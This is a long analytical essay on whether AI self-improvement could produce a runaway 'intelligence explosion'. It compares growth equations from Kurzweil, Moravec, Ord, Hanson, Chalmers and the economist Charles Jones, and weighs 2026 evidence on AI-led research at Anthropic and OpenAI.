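The correct solution is W = W₀ e^((k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. This is a double exponential, as Kurzweil intended. If k and g are both 0.1 and W₀ is 1, it is the middle curve in the table above, and W is about 2 × 10²³ after 40 years. A curve of the printed form whose growth rate also starts at 10 per cent a year, and rises by one percentage point annually, reaches only about 160,000 in the same time. Sandberg repeats the mistake in his survey, where he gives the solution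 as e^(Ct²) and calls it a double exponential.

The mistake doesn't affect Kurzweil's conclusion that growth would be a surge, since neither curve has an asymptote. It doesn't affect his dates either, because he took them from a separate formula that he had fitted to twentieth-century computers:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is a true double exponential. According to the formula, the doubling time of computing power fell from about four years in 1900 to a little over one year in 2000. Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By the formula, $1,000 would buy that capacity around 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049.

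In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec argued that making power proportional to knowledge (W) was too pessimistic, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. For example, an algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, a computer design might get twice as much computation from the same number of logic gates, and a circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together the three give an eightfold gain, so power grows as e^W.

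With a constant number of human researchers working at a steady pace, knowledge (W) rises in a straight line and computing power (V) grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, dW/dt = e^W. Moravec's solution is V = −1/t, with t negative until the asymptote at t = 0. He also got an asymptote when humans kept contributing at their old pace. Knowledge then grows steadily for a long time, while the computers' share is small, and later curves sharply upwards.

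Moravec soon decided that e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and searching a growing stock of knowledge takes computation. He tried weaker assumptions to see when the asymptote would disappear. It remained when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root or fourth root and, to his surprise, even when power grew only as the square of knowledge.

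The squared version can describe a case in which the power of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge, W, so total power is W². If humans also contribute at a steady rate, dW/dt = 1 + W². Moravec's printed solution, W = tan(t), is correct and becomes infinite at t = π/2.

| Assumption | Equation, with constants left out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power is proportional to knowledge | dW/dt = W | Exponential, no asymptote |
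| Spending also grows at its own steady rate | dW/dt = e^t W | Double exponential, no asymptote |
| The number of computers also grows in proportion to knowledge | dW/dt = 1 + W² | Asymptote |
| Every innovation multiplies the effect of the others | dW/dt = e^W | Asymptote |

In 1999 Moravec guessed that growth just short of a vertical asymptote would be too fast to compute. His 2003 equations showed that he was wrong, because they gave double and triple exponentials, which have simple formulas.

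Kurzweil concluded that "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions" determines whether the singularity is a "wall", where change becomes infinite, or a "surge". In his own model, there is a wall if spending on computers rises in proportion to what people know about building them, but not if it rises at a fixed rate regardless of what computers can do.

Sandberg found it unclear why Kurzweil had made spending independent of knowledge, since better technology should enrich the economy that pays for computers. He wrote that any positive feedback from knowledge to spending would produce an asymptote, which is slightly too strong. If spending rose only with the logarithm of knowledge, growth would follow A ln A and have no asymptote. There would be an asymptote if spending rose with any fixed positive power of knowledge, however small.

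Kurzweil later defended a logarithm of this kind in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes. He argued that the internet doesn't become twice as valuable to him when its number of users doubles. If its value to each person grows as log n, its value to all n users grows as n log n, much more slowly than the n² of Metcalfe's law, a popular rule of thumb. Kurzweil also thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential. Only the argument about users is a reason to prefer one equation to another, because a curve with an asymptote can describe growth well for decades even if it stops holding before the asymptote.

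### Ord's result on generation time

All these equations assume that each gain in ability starts producing further gains immediately. In practice, when an AI system helps to build a better one, the new system can't contribute until people or machines have designed, trained and tested it. Ord compares this delay to the feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. In AI research, the steps can last months or years.

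Ord uses "generation time", a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, for the time one round of improvement takes. His main result is that a fixed generation time rules out a vertical asymptote, however large each improvement is. Only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total on that date is finite.

For example, each round could add A² to A, the rule that produces a hyperbola when growth is continuous. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after the sixth round, more than ten trillion. If each round takes a month, this takes six months. The growth is super-exponential and not gradual, even though it has no vertical asymptote.

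An asymptote becomes possible when the rounds get shorter. If the first round lasts 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months. If ability also doubles in every round, it becomes infinite at the end of the second year.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process like this in 1985. If AI systems do the work of improving computers, and computing speed doubles in two years, the AI researchers then think twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so speed becomes infinite four years after the process began. Solomonoff's full model, which Sandberg sets out, also includes the money spent on AI. At a high level of spending, it reaches its asymptote in under five years. A tenfold cut in spending delays this to about 11 years, and a hundredfold cut to a little over 21, which is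 less than five times as long.

Ord proves that an asymptote in a process of this kind requires two things:

- **The Zeno condition:** the lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time. Ord named it after the ancient philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. Rounds that shrink in proportion to 1/n are not short enough, while rounds that shrink in proportion to 1/n^1.01 are.
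- **The boundlessness condition:** ability must grow past every finite level if the rounds continue forever. The gains may shrink, provided that they don't add up to a finite total.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord illustrates this with two processes. The figures here assume that the first round of each lasts a year and that ability, A, starts at 1. In the first process, the rounds shrink as 1/n, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. After four rounds, or a little over two years, A has about 620 digits, but the curve never reaches an asymptote. In the second, the rounds shrink as 1/n^1.01, and the nth round adds only 1/n to A. This process has an asymptote after about 100 years, but after 13 years and a million rounds, A has risen only to about 15.

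The theorem shows that equations with an asymptote rely on rounds whose length falls towards zero, an assumption that is hard to see when the equations are continuous. A falling doubling time can therefore mislead forecasters, because it can fall towards zero without any asymptote if the rounds keep the same length and the gains grow quickly enough. The theorem does not establish whether an intelligence explosion would be abrupt.

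### What ends the growth

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could make generation times arbitrarily short. Replacing the current method of printing advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model within seconds, but these rewrites change only a small part of the system, and Ord expects their gains to run out soon if the rest stays the same.

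Once the rounds reach their shortest possible length, the kind of growth depends on the size of each gain. If every round adds a fixed amount, ability rises in a straight line. If every round adds a fixed percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible, ability grows exponentially. He describes an intelligence explosion of this kind in four phases:

1. Human researchers improve AI at a roughly steady exponential rate.
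2. AI does more and more of the research, so the rounds shorten and growth becomes super-exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. Ability approaches an upper limit and levels off.

Growth in the third phase depends heavily on how short a round can get. Suppose again that the rounds last 12, 6 and 3 months and that ability doubles in each. If no round can take less than three months, ability has grown eightfold after 21 months and then grows sixteenfold a year. If rounds can shrink to a week, ability has grown 64-fold after nearly two years and then doubles every week, or more than a thousand trillion-fold a year. Neither curve has a vertical asymptote. The first would be a surge in More's sense, while the second would seem like a wall to almost anyone living through it, unless an upper limit stopped it early.

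Ord doesn't estimate how short the rounds could become. His claim that there is some minimum seems sound, because every computation and signal takes time. But the case for a manageable surge requires a fairly long minimum, and its length depends on facts about chips, training and experiments. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their current generation times. He also warns that AI research would not be safe just because growth had no asymptote, since even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

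Growth measurements alone may not show whether a curve has a vertical asymptote. Suppose a measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. An economist who assumed that f was a power of A would take this as evidence of an asymptote. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which has no vertical asymptote and is the same kind of curve as Kurzweil's printed solution. Whether there is an asymptote depends on how f behaves at every higher level of ability, and early data do not cover those levels.

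### What an asymptote in a model means

An infinite value on a scale doesn't always represent anything infinite in the world. Ord gives the example of the average time a machine works between failures. If the machine stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it completes correctly only rises to 100 per cent. He applies the same reasoning to the time horizon that the AI evaluator METR uses, which is the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes human experts. An infinite time horizon would show that AI could do tasks of the kind tested with perfect reliability, not that it was infinitely intelligent or even that it matched people at everything.

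Whether growth is exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. But an Elo rating is based on the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by the odds themselves. A vertical asymptote depends less on the scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite by some date, so does its logarithm.

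World population is the best-known real quantity to have followed a curve with a vertical asymptote for a long time. The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people produce more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. For most of history, better technology also allowed more people to survive, and the larger population produced still more ideas. In Kremer's model, the percentage growth rate is proportional to population, so dP/dt = kP², whose solution is a hyperbola. His tests supported this for most of history. He also found that, among societies that had no contact with each other, those that started with more people had faster technological progress and population growth.

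In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve with a vertical asymptote to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Their formula was N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/τ^0.99, where N is the population and τ is the number of years left before the asymptote. It matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7 per cent and predicted an infinite population late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

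The authors chose Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, as a joke. Time magazine reported that he did not really expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says that von Foerster wanted to persuade people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it. The "doomsday" paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population steady by reducing the average family to slightly more than two children.

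The date passed in November 2026 with a little over eight billion people on Earth. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the formula remained fairly accurate until about 1993. Sandberg says that population stopped following hyperbolic growth around 1970. The two dates are compatible because the population in 1970 was about 3.7 billion, while the formula gave 3.3 billion. Growth began to slow around then, but the formula's figure stayed below the real total for two more decades. It then rose far above the real total, reaching 45 billion for late 2022, when there were about eight billion people.

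The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation doesn't allow for this, but the paper does. The formula also breaks down in the distant past. As von Foerster and colleagues pointed out, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Although the formula fails at both ends of the curve, it described almost two thousand years of population growth well.

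Some economists would reject growth curves with a vertical asymptote from the start. Sandberg discusses a paper by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who require that knowledge never become infinite in a finite time and never start from zero at a finite date in the past. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to a power of its present level, only exponential growth meets both requirements. Sandberg objects that a simple model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain points where quantities become infinite, and physicists take these as signs that the theories stop applying there. He would judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present, because other factors are likely to take over near the asymptote.

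Ord takes the same view. If the quantity has some limit, however high, growth must depart from the curve before it reaches the asymptote. But the curve could still describe much of the rise well, perhaps across many orders of magnitude.

The equation doesn't show what will end the growth. Sandberg describes a model of cities in which wealth and innovation grow faster than population, so the growth equation has a vertical asymptote. The model predicts that a shortage of resources will cause a collapse first, unless an innovation relaxes the limit and starts a new cycle. Each cycle is shorter than the last, so the innovations have to come faster and faster. World population left its curve much more gently, beginning more than fifty years before the predicted date, as people in one country after another had smaller families.

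## Whether smarter minds can keep making smarter minds faster

World population rose steeply for as long as more people produced more ideas and more ideas supported more people. An intelligence explosion depends on a similar loop, in which each gain in ability makes the next one easier. Good took that loop for granted in 1965. Hanson challenged it in his 1998 critique of Vinge by asking what would happen if the next gain were harder.

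### An engineer who makes itself 1 per cent smarter

Hanson thought that some of Vinge's readers imagined a single engineer whose job is to repeatedly make itself 1 per cent smarter. In this picture, a smarter engineer works proportionately faster and the task stays equally hard. If the first step takes a month, the second takes 1/1.01 of a month, the third 1/1.01², and so on. Infinitely many steps would take 1/(1 − 1/1.01) = 101 months, so the engineer would become infinitely intelligent in about eight and a half years.

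The result changes if the engineer makes the easiest improvements first and each step is harder than the last.

| Rise in difficulty per step | First doubling of ability | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 months | 25 months | 13 months | Infinite after 101 months |
| 0.5 per cent | 59 months | 42 months | 30 months | Infinite after 202 months |
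| 1 per cent | 70 months | 70 months | 70 months | Exponential growth |
| 2 per cent | 100 months | 200 months | 398 months | Close to a straight line |

Rising difficulty doesn't prevent a runaway by itself. It has to rise at least as fast as the engineer's ability.

Hanson gave several examples of learners who improve their own ability to improve without runaway growth. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of extra schooling eventually declines. Factory workers get faster with practice, but their productivity typically follows a power law. For example, each doubling of a factory's total output might cut the time per item by a fifth. Going from 1,000 items to 2,000 would then bring the same proportional improvement as going from one item to two. Faster work also speeds up practice, which creates a feedback loop, but total output would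 still grow only as about the 1.5th power of time, which is slower than any exponential.

His third example was the Flynn effect, the large rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. Hanson attributed it to better ways of thinking and teaching. If smarter generations had found even better ways, scores might have accelerated, but they rose steadily. This is weak evidence against an explosion, because a child takes about 25 years to become a teacher or a parent, so a century allows only four generations of such improvement.

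Moore's law is closer to the case Vinge had in mind. For decades, better computers made chip designers more capable, but chips did not improve any faster. Hanson concluded that the design work had become harder as the engineers became "smarter". He also argued that faster thinking would cut the cost of some kinds of production once, raising world output but not its later growth rate. He accepted that a bigger economy might grow faster, but this feedback had already operated for millennia, so he saw no reason to expect more from it than the historical trend.

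### Yudkowsky's answer

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky's main answer was that none of the familiar examples involved a mind improving itself. Chip designers improved computers, but their own brains stayed the same. A roughly constant mind working on ever harder problems could well produce steady progress. But an AI that rewrote the program it thinks with would improve its own ability to make further improvements, so he argued that past steady progress was a poor guide to how fast such an AI would improve.

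Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team built computer tools and used them to build better tools, explicitly to improve its own ability to improve. The team was influential, but its abilities did not grow far beyond everyone else's. Yudkowsky replied that this feedback loop was too weak, since a better text editor speeds up only a small part of a programmer's work and does not improve the programmer's brain.

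Yudkowsky also thought a gradual outcome was unlikely. He argued that if a mind's improvements feed back into that mind, the process should either die out quickly or explode, and that only a narrow range of diminishing returns would produce a steady climb. The table above partly supports him, because growth is exactly exponential only when difficulty rises by 1 per cent a step. But the engineer who faces a 2 per cent rise keeps improving without exploding, and becomes eight times as capable in 58 years. A faster first step would shorten that time in proportion.

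In a later report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky drew evidence from human evolution. Human brains are only about three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but humans can do vastly more, and successive gains apparently did not require ever more natural selection. Hanson attributed the gap in ability to language, which let people share and accumulate innovations, so much of it might come from societies rather than individual brains. If so, a slightly better brain adds much less ability than Yudkowsky supposed.

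### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Chalmers set out the argument for an explosion more formally in 2010. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at the human level, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
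3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Each premise assumes that there are no obstacles, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest. The third premise depends on repeating Good's step, in which a machine designs a better one. This requires that the gains not dwindle away, so Chalmers proposed the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

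If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass a hundred times its original level at the 49th improvement. If the first gain were 10 per cent and each later gain were half the one before, the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent. The thesis rules out the second case but doesn't cover how long a generation takes, so Chalmers needed a further assumption to make the rise fast, for example that faster minds also design faster.

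The philosopher David Thorstad argued against the thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. According to Harris's summary of the paper, Chalmers supported the thesis mainly with the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer. A fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person thus led to a huge difference in what they could design. Thorstad objected that this shows at most that the thesis holds at one point on the scale, whereas an explosion requires it to hold all the way up. He added that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design a computer.

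Thorstad also thought Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* failed. Bostrom claimed that roughly constant design effort had doubled computer capacity every 18 months, so extra effort from AI should greatly speed up this growth. But the effort wasn't constant. By one leading estimate, from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going by spending far more on research.

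Thorstad also objects that better hardware improves performance surprisingly little. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Researchers studying chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This finding depends partly on the scale used to measure performance, because a chess rating is itself a logarithm. But it still counts against inferring a 33-million-fold rise in intelligence from the number of transistors.

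Several readers answered Thorstad in the forum discussion under Harris's summary. One pointed out that standard economic models produce accelerating growth even when ideas get harder to find, if AI can do most work and people can turn output into more AI workers. A defender of the paper replied that Thorstad never meant diminishing returns to be decisive. He had listed them among several reasons for doubt, then asked for a strong argument on the other side and did not find one.

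Another reader similarly argued that humans must be close to the least intelligent creatures that could design something smarter than themselves, since they have only just become able to try. It would therefore be a strange coincidence if improvement became very difficult just above the human level. This is a good reason to expect that better minds are possible, but it is little help in estimating how quickly anyone will find them. The same reader complained that Thorstad had not said what evidence would persuade him, short of an explosion itself. Economists' models of research partly answer this complaint by expressing the disagreement as quantities that people can try to measure.

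### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the central equation in 1995, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to AI research:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI research, it usually stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given amount of computing power can do.
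- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ allows for duplicated effort and problems of coordination, and is at most 1. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers achieve only about 1.5 times as much.
- β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and is above 0.

If the number of researchers stays the same, the equation gives growth slower than exponential, because every discovery makes the next one harder. Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially only because the population had grown as well.

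AI changes this because software can supply the labour. If AI systems can do research as well as people, the amount of AI labour is L = C × A, where C is the computing power available to run them. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, the curve meets the blow-up condition if λ is greater than β, because the exponent of A is then above 1. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies research output by 2^λ by adding labour, but it also makes research harder, which divides the percentage gain by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In Hanson's engineer example, λ is 1 and β is the rate at which the engineer's task gets harder.

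Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling after AI takes over takes one month. If β is 0.48, each doubling takes 8 per cent less time than the last. Efficiency grows a thousandfold in about seven months and, in the equation, becomes infinite after twelve and a half. If β is 0.75, each doubling takes 11 per cent longer than the last and efficiency never becomes infinite, but it still grows 32-fold in a little over six months and a thousandfold in 17 months. Economists would call the second process a fizzle, but a thousandfold increase in the number of AI researchers within a year and a half would look like an explosion to most people living through it.

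Transhumanists who expect a rapid rise in intelligence without a singularity need β to exceed λ, but they do not need feedback to be weak. If β is only slightly larger than λ, intelligence can rise extremely fast at first and then slow down on its own.

Ord points out an important gap in the model, which describes more minds, or cheaper ones, but not smarter ones. He therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Extra copies of a limited mind may help as little as extra speed helps Vinge's fast-thinking dog. This isn't a problem if AI systems already match human researchers, as the model assumes. But if they match them only at some tasks, the copies would all work on those tasks and leave the others undone.

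### Estimating the returns to research

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but their ratio is easier to estimate. When research labour and technology both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of labour. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes this as a common way to estimate the returns to AI software research, which he calls r. Feedback accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles if it is below 1.

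If chips improved at the constant rate of Moore's law while research productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort must have risen eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. At one doubling every two years, the chips went through about 21 doublings in the same period, which puts r at roughly 5, far above the threshold. Thorstad was right that progress on chips became much harder, but chips improved so much faster than research effort grew that the same history suggests an explosion, if better chips could supply the researchers. In practice, better chips would also require new factories, which take years to build.

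Estimates for software vary much more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested published methods from 2019 to 2025. They combined each year's model design with each year's public training text, trained small models and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies.

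If research inputs double every year, the slower rate gives an r of about 0.9, just below the threshold, and the faster one gives 3.3. If inputs quadruple every year, both values halve. The answer can therefore depend on what is measured, even if everyone accepts the data. Patel and Han looked only at public methods and the first stage of training, while companies keep their best methods secret and have improved the later stages a great deal. Inputs are also hard to count because they include people, computing power and now AI labour.

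Davidson examined another possible bias, which arises because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a design called "mixture of experts", which uses only part of a model at a time, makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. Companies have been training on more computing power each year, so they credit the design with the larger figure. If AI took over software research while the supply of chips stayed fixed, researchers would get less from each new idea.

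He shows how a company could correct for this. Suppose its 2026 model used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. The usual calculation gives a gain of about 3.3-fold. The company could instead train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 amount of computing power, 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match this smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. With these illustrative numbers, r falls by about a quarter, so an estimate above 1.3 would stay above the threshold. Davidson thinks the correction is probably small because companies measure their progress every few months, so computing power has little time to grow between measurements.

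### Whether computing power holds research back

The equation also assumes that labour alone can keep research moving. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which requires chips. If AI supplied a thousand times as many researchers on a fixed stock of chips, each would have less than a thousandth of the computing power for experiments, because the AI researchers would also run on some of those chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) identified two such limits in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Researchers might need fast-growing computing power to discover better algorithms, and progress might have to wait for new systems to finish training.

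Thorstad objected more generally that AI progress needs improvements in many components, and the slowest one could limit the overall pace. One of the forum replies disputed this because the components can substitute for each other. Researchers who lack data can look for algorithms that learn from less of it, or use computing power to produce more. Those who run out of algorithmic ideas can train larger models. The reply conceded that data was a more plausible bottleneck than the other components, a concession that matters more given Patel and Han's finding that data brought most of the measured gains.

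Better thinking can replace only some experiments. Good judgement lets a researcher skip experiments that would have failed, and a good theory can replace many trials. But a researcher who wants to know how a method behaves in a very large model may have to train one.

AI companies' recent experience supports both sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Better ideas have therefore brought large gains without ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If researchers need chips to find these ideas, a chip shortage could slow algorithmic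 progress even though the finished models take relatively little computing power to train.

### AI-led research in 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing enough AI research for people to check directly whether smarter AI was speeding up the development of still smarter AI. In September, Anthropic estimated, relying on ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, with people supervising only at a high level. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation GovAI, puts the share five months earlier at 1 per cent. GovAI expects a much larger effect if AI takes over the rest of the work, because only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI and copies of AI systems could add the equivalent of millions more.

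Claude's share of the work is different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude instantly did tasks that used to fill 26 per cent of the staff's time, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining 74 per cent would still take as long as before. The real effect could be smaller, because Claude may do extra work that nobody would otherwise have done, or larger, because it also helps people with the tasks they lead.

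METR estimated the speed-up in November, after Anthropic gave it unusual access to the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI alone produced a 1.7-fold speed-up. They had not expected such a large effect so soon, and all of them now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI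 ones.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards,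 7.1 times as fast.

This is the sharpest break in any published measure of AI progress in 2026, but AIs doing research need not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI solved a problem with scaling up pretraining after struggling with it for two years. On this account, the company could then apply two years of accumulated human research and use computing power it had not been able to exploit before. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model it released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A backlog like this produces a burst of progress that should end when the backlog is gone.

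The earlier part of the record fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could come from how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this himself. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. As Kaplan explains, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149, mostly because of reinforcement learning. Since capability can rise this much while loss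 hardly moves, a seven-fold faster fall in loss does not mean seven-fold faster progress.

Reinforcement learning may also explain part of METR's finding about Anthropic. A later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speedup, so Anthropic's might also come from a training method, one it adopted later. If AI-led research were driving a self-reinforcing loop, one would expect the leading company to speed up a second time, but each had sped up only once.

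Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar pattern across the industry. On three measures of capability, progress became two to three times as fast around the time reasoning models appeared. A fourth, based on machine-learning problems that give the model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such tasks. An intelligence explosion would require AI to improve at everything that research involves, including the parts for which companies have no convenient training tasks.

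Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark forecasts with AI's work inside OpenAI and Google. Forecasters had extrapolated from benchmarks to estimate the length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability. Their estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's systems completed in its own research and 41 times as long as the figure for Google, and Naam found that the gap was growing. This is evidence against using benchmark curves to measure research ability. AI may still have sped up research, because even short tasks add up when it does thousands of them.

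### Faster progress and accelerating progress

A company that permanently doubles its speed makes two years of progress every year, measured at its old pace. This large change doesn't lead to an explosion, which requires the speed to keep rising because of the feedback loop itself. In the forum debate about Thorstad's paper, one participant similarly distinguished accelerated growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from accelerating growth, whose rate keeps increasing.

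Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, applied a version of this distinction to the evidence from Anthropic. He became much more confident that AI would soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He divided the loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models.

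Davidson thought the evidence for the first stage had become much stronger, since a moderate gain in capability had brought a large increase in useful labour. On the second stage, he argued that a twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out economists' strongest claims about bottlenecks, but not the milder claim, which he had always found more plausible, that the shortage would come later. He thought the case for the third stage was slightly stronger, because reinforcement learning had brought more progress for a given effort than he had expected. He added that if AI labour did not cause the recent acceleration, progress must have become easier to make, which would also favour an explosion. That inference is weaker if the gains came from a backlog, which a company can use up only once.

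The months in which AI takes over research are also a poor time to test whether r is above 1. While AI's share of the work is rising, total research labour grows quickly, so progress speeds up whether the returns are strong or weak. In the example with a λ of 0.6, the explosion and the fizzle would both show a similar rapid increase during the handover. One company's doublings would become shorter and the other's longer only once AI did all the work and the supply of chips changed little. Even then, the fifth doubling would come after 4.3 months in one case and 6.2 in the other, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide.

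With better data, researchers could tell the two cases apart earlier. Davidson asks AI companies to publish how efficient their new methods are at the previous year's scale, which would remove the effect of extra computing power from estimates of r. Outsiders would also need to know how fast the companies' research inputs are growing and how much of that growth comes from AI.

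## Upper limits on intelligence, natural and agreed

If intelligence has an upper limit, feedback between smarter minds and better designs cannot push it past that limit, however strong the feedback is. But the limit does not determine how quickly intelligence rises, so the increase could still be abrupt.

### A steep curve with a ceiling

The hyperbolic curve dA/dt = 0.1A² becomes infinite after ten years if ability, A, starts at 1. One extra factor gives the same curve a ceiling of 1,000:

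dA/dt = 0.1A²(1 − A/1000)

While A is small, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and barely affects growth. As A approaches 1,000, the factor falls to zero and growth stops, so there is no vertical asymptote. The first tenfold gain takes nine years, but the rise from 10 to 500 takes only about one more year. Without the ceiling, A would reach 500 25 days sooner.

The curve's percentage growth rate keeps rising until A reaches 500, and 11 days later A is at 900. An observer who waited for growth to slow before believing in a ceiling would not believe in one until the rise was nearly over.

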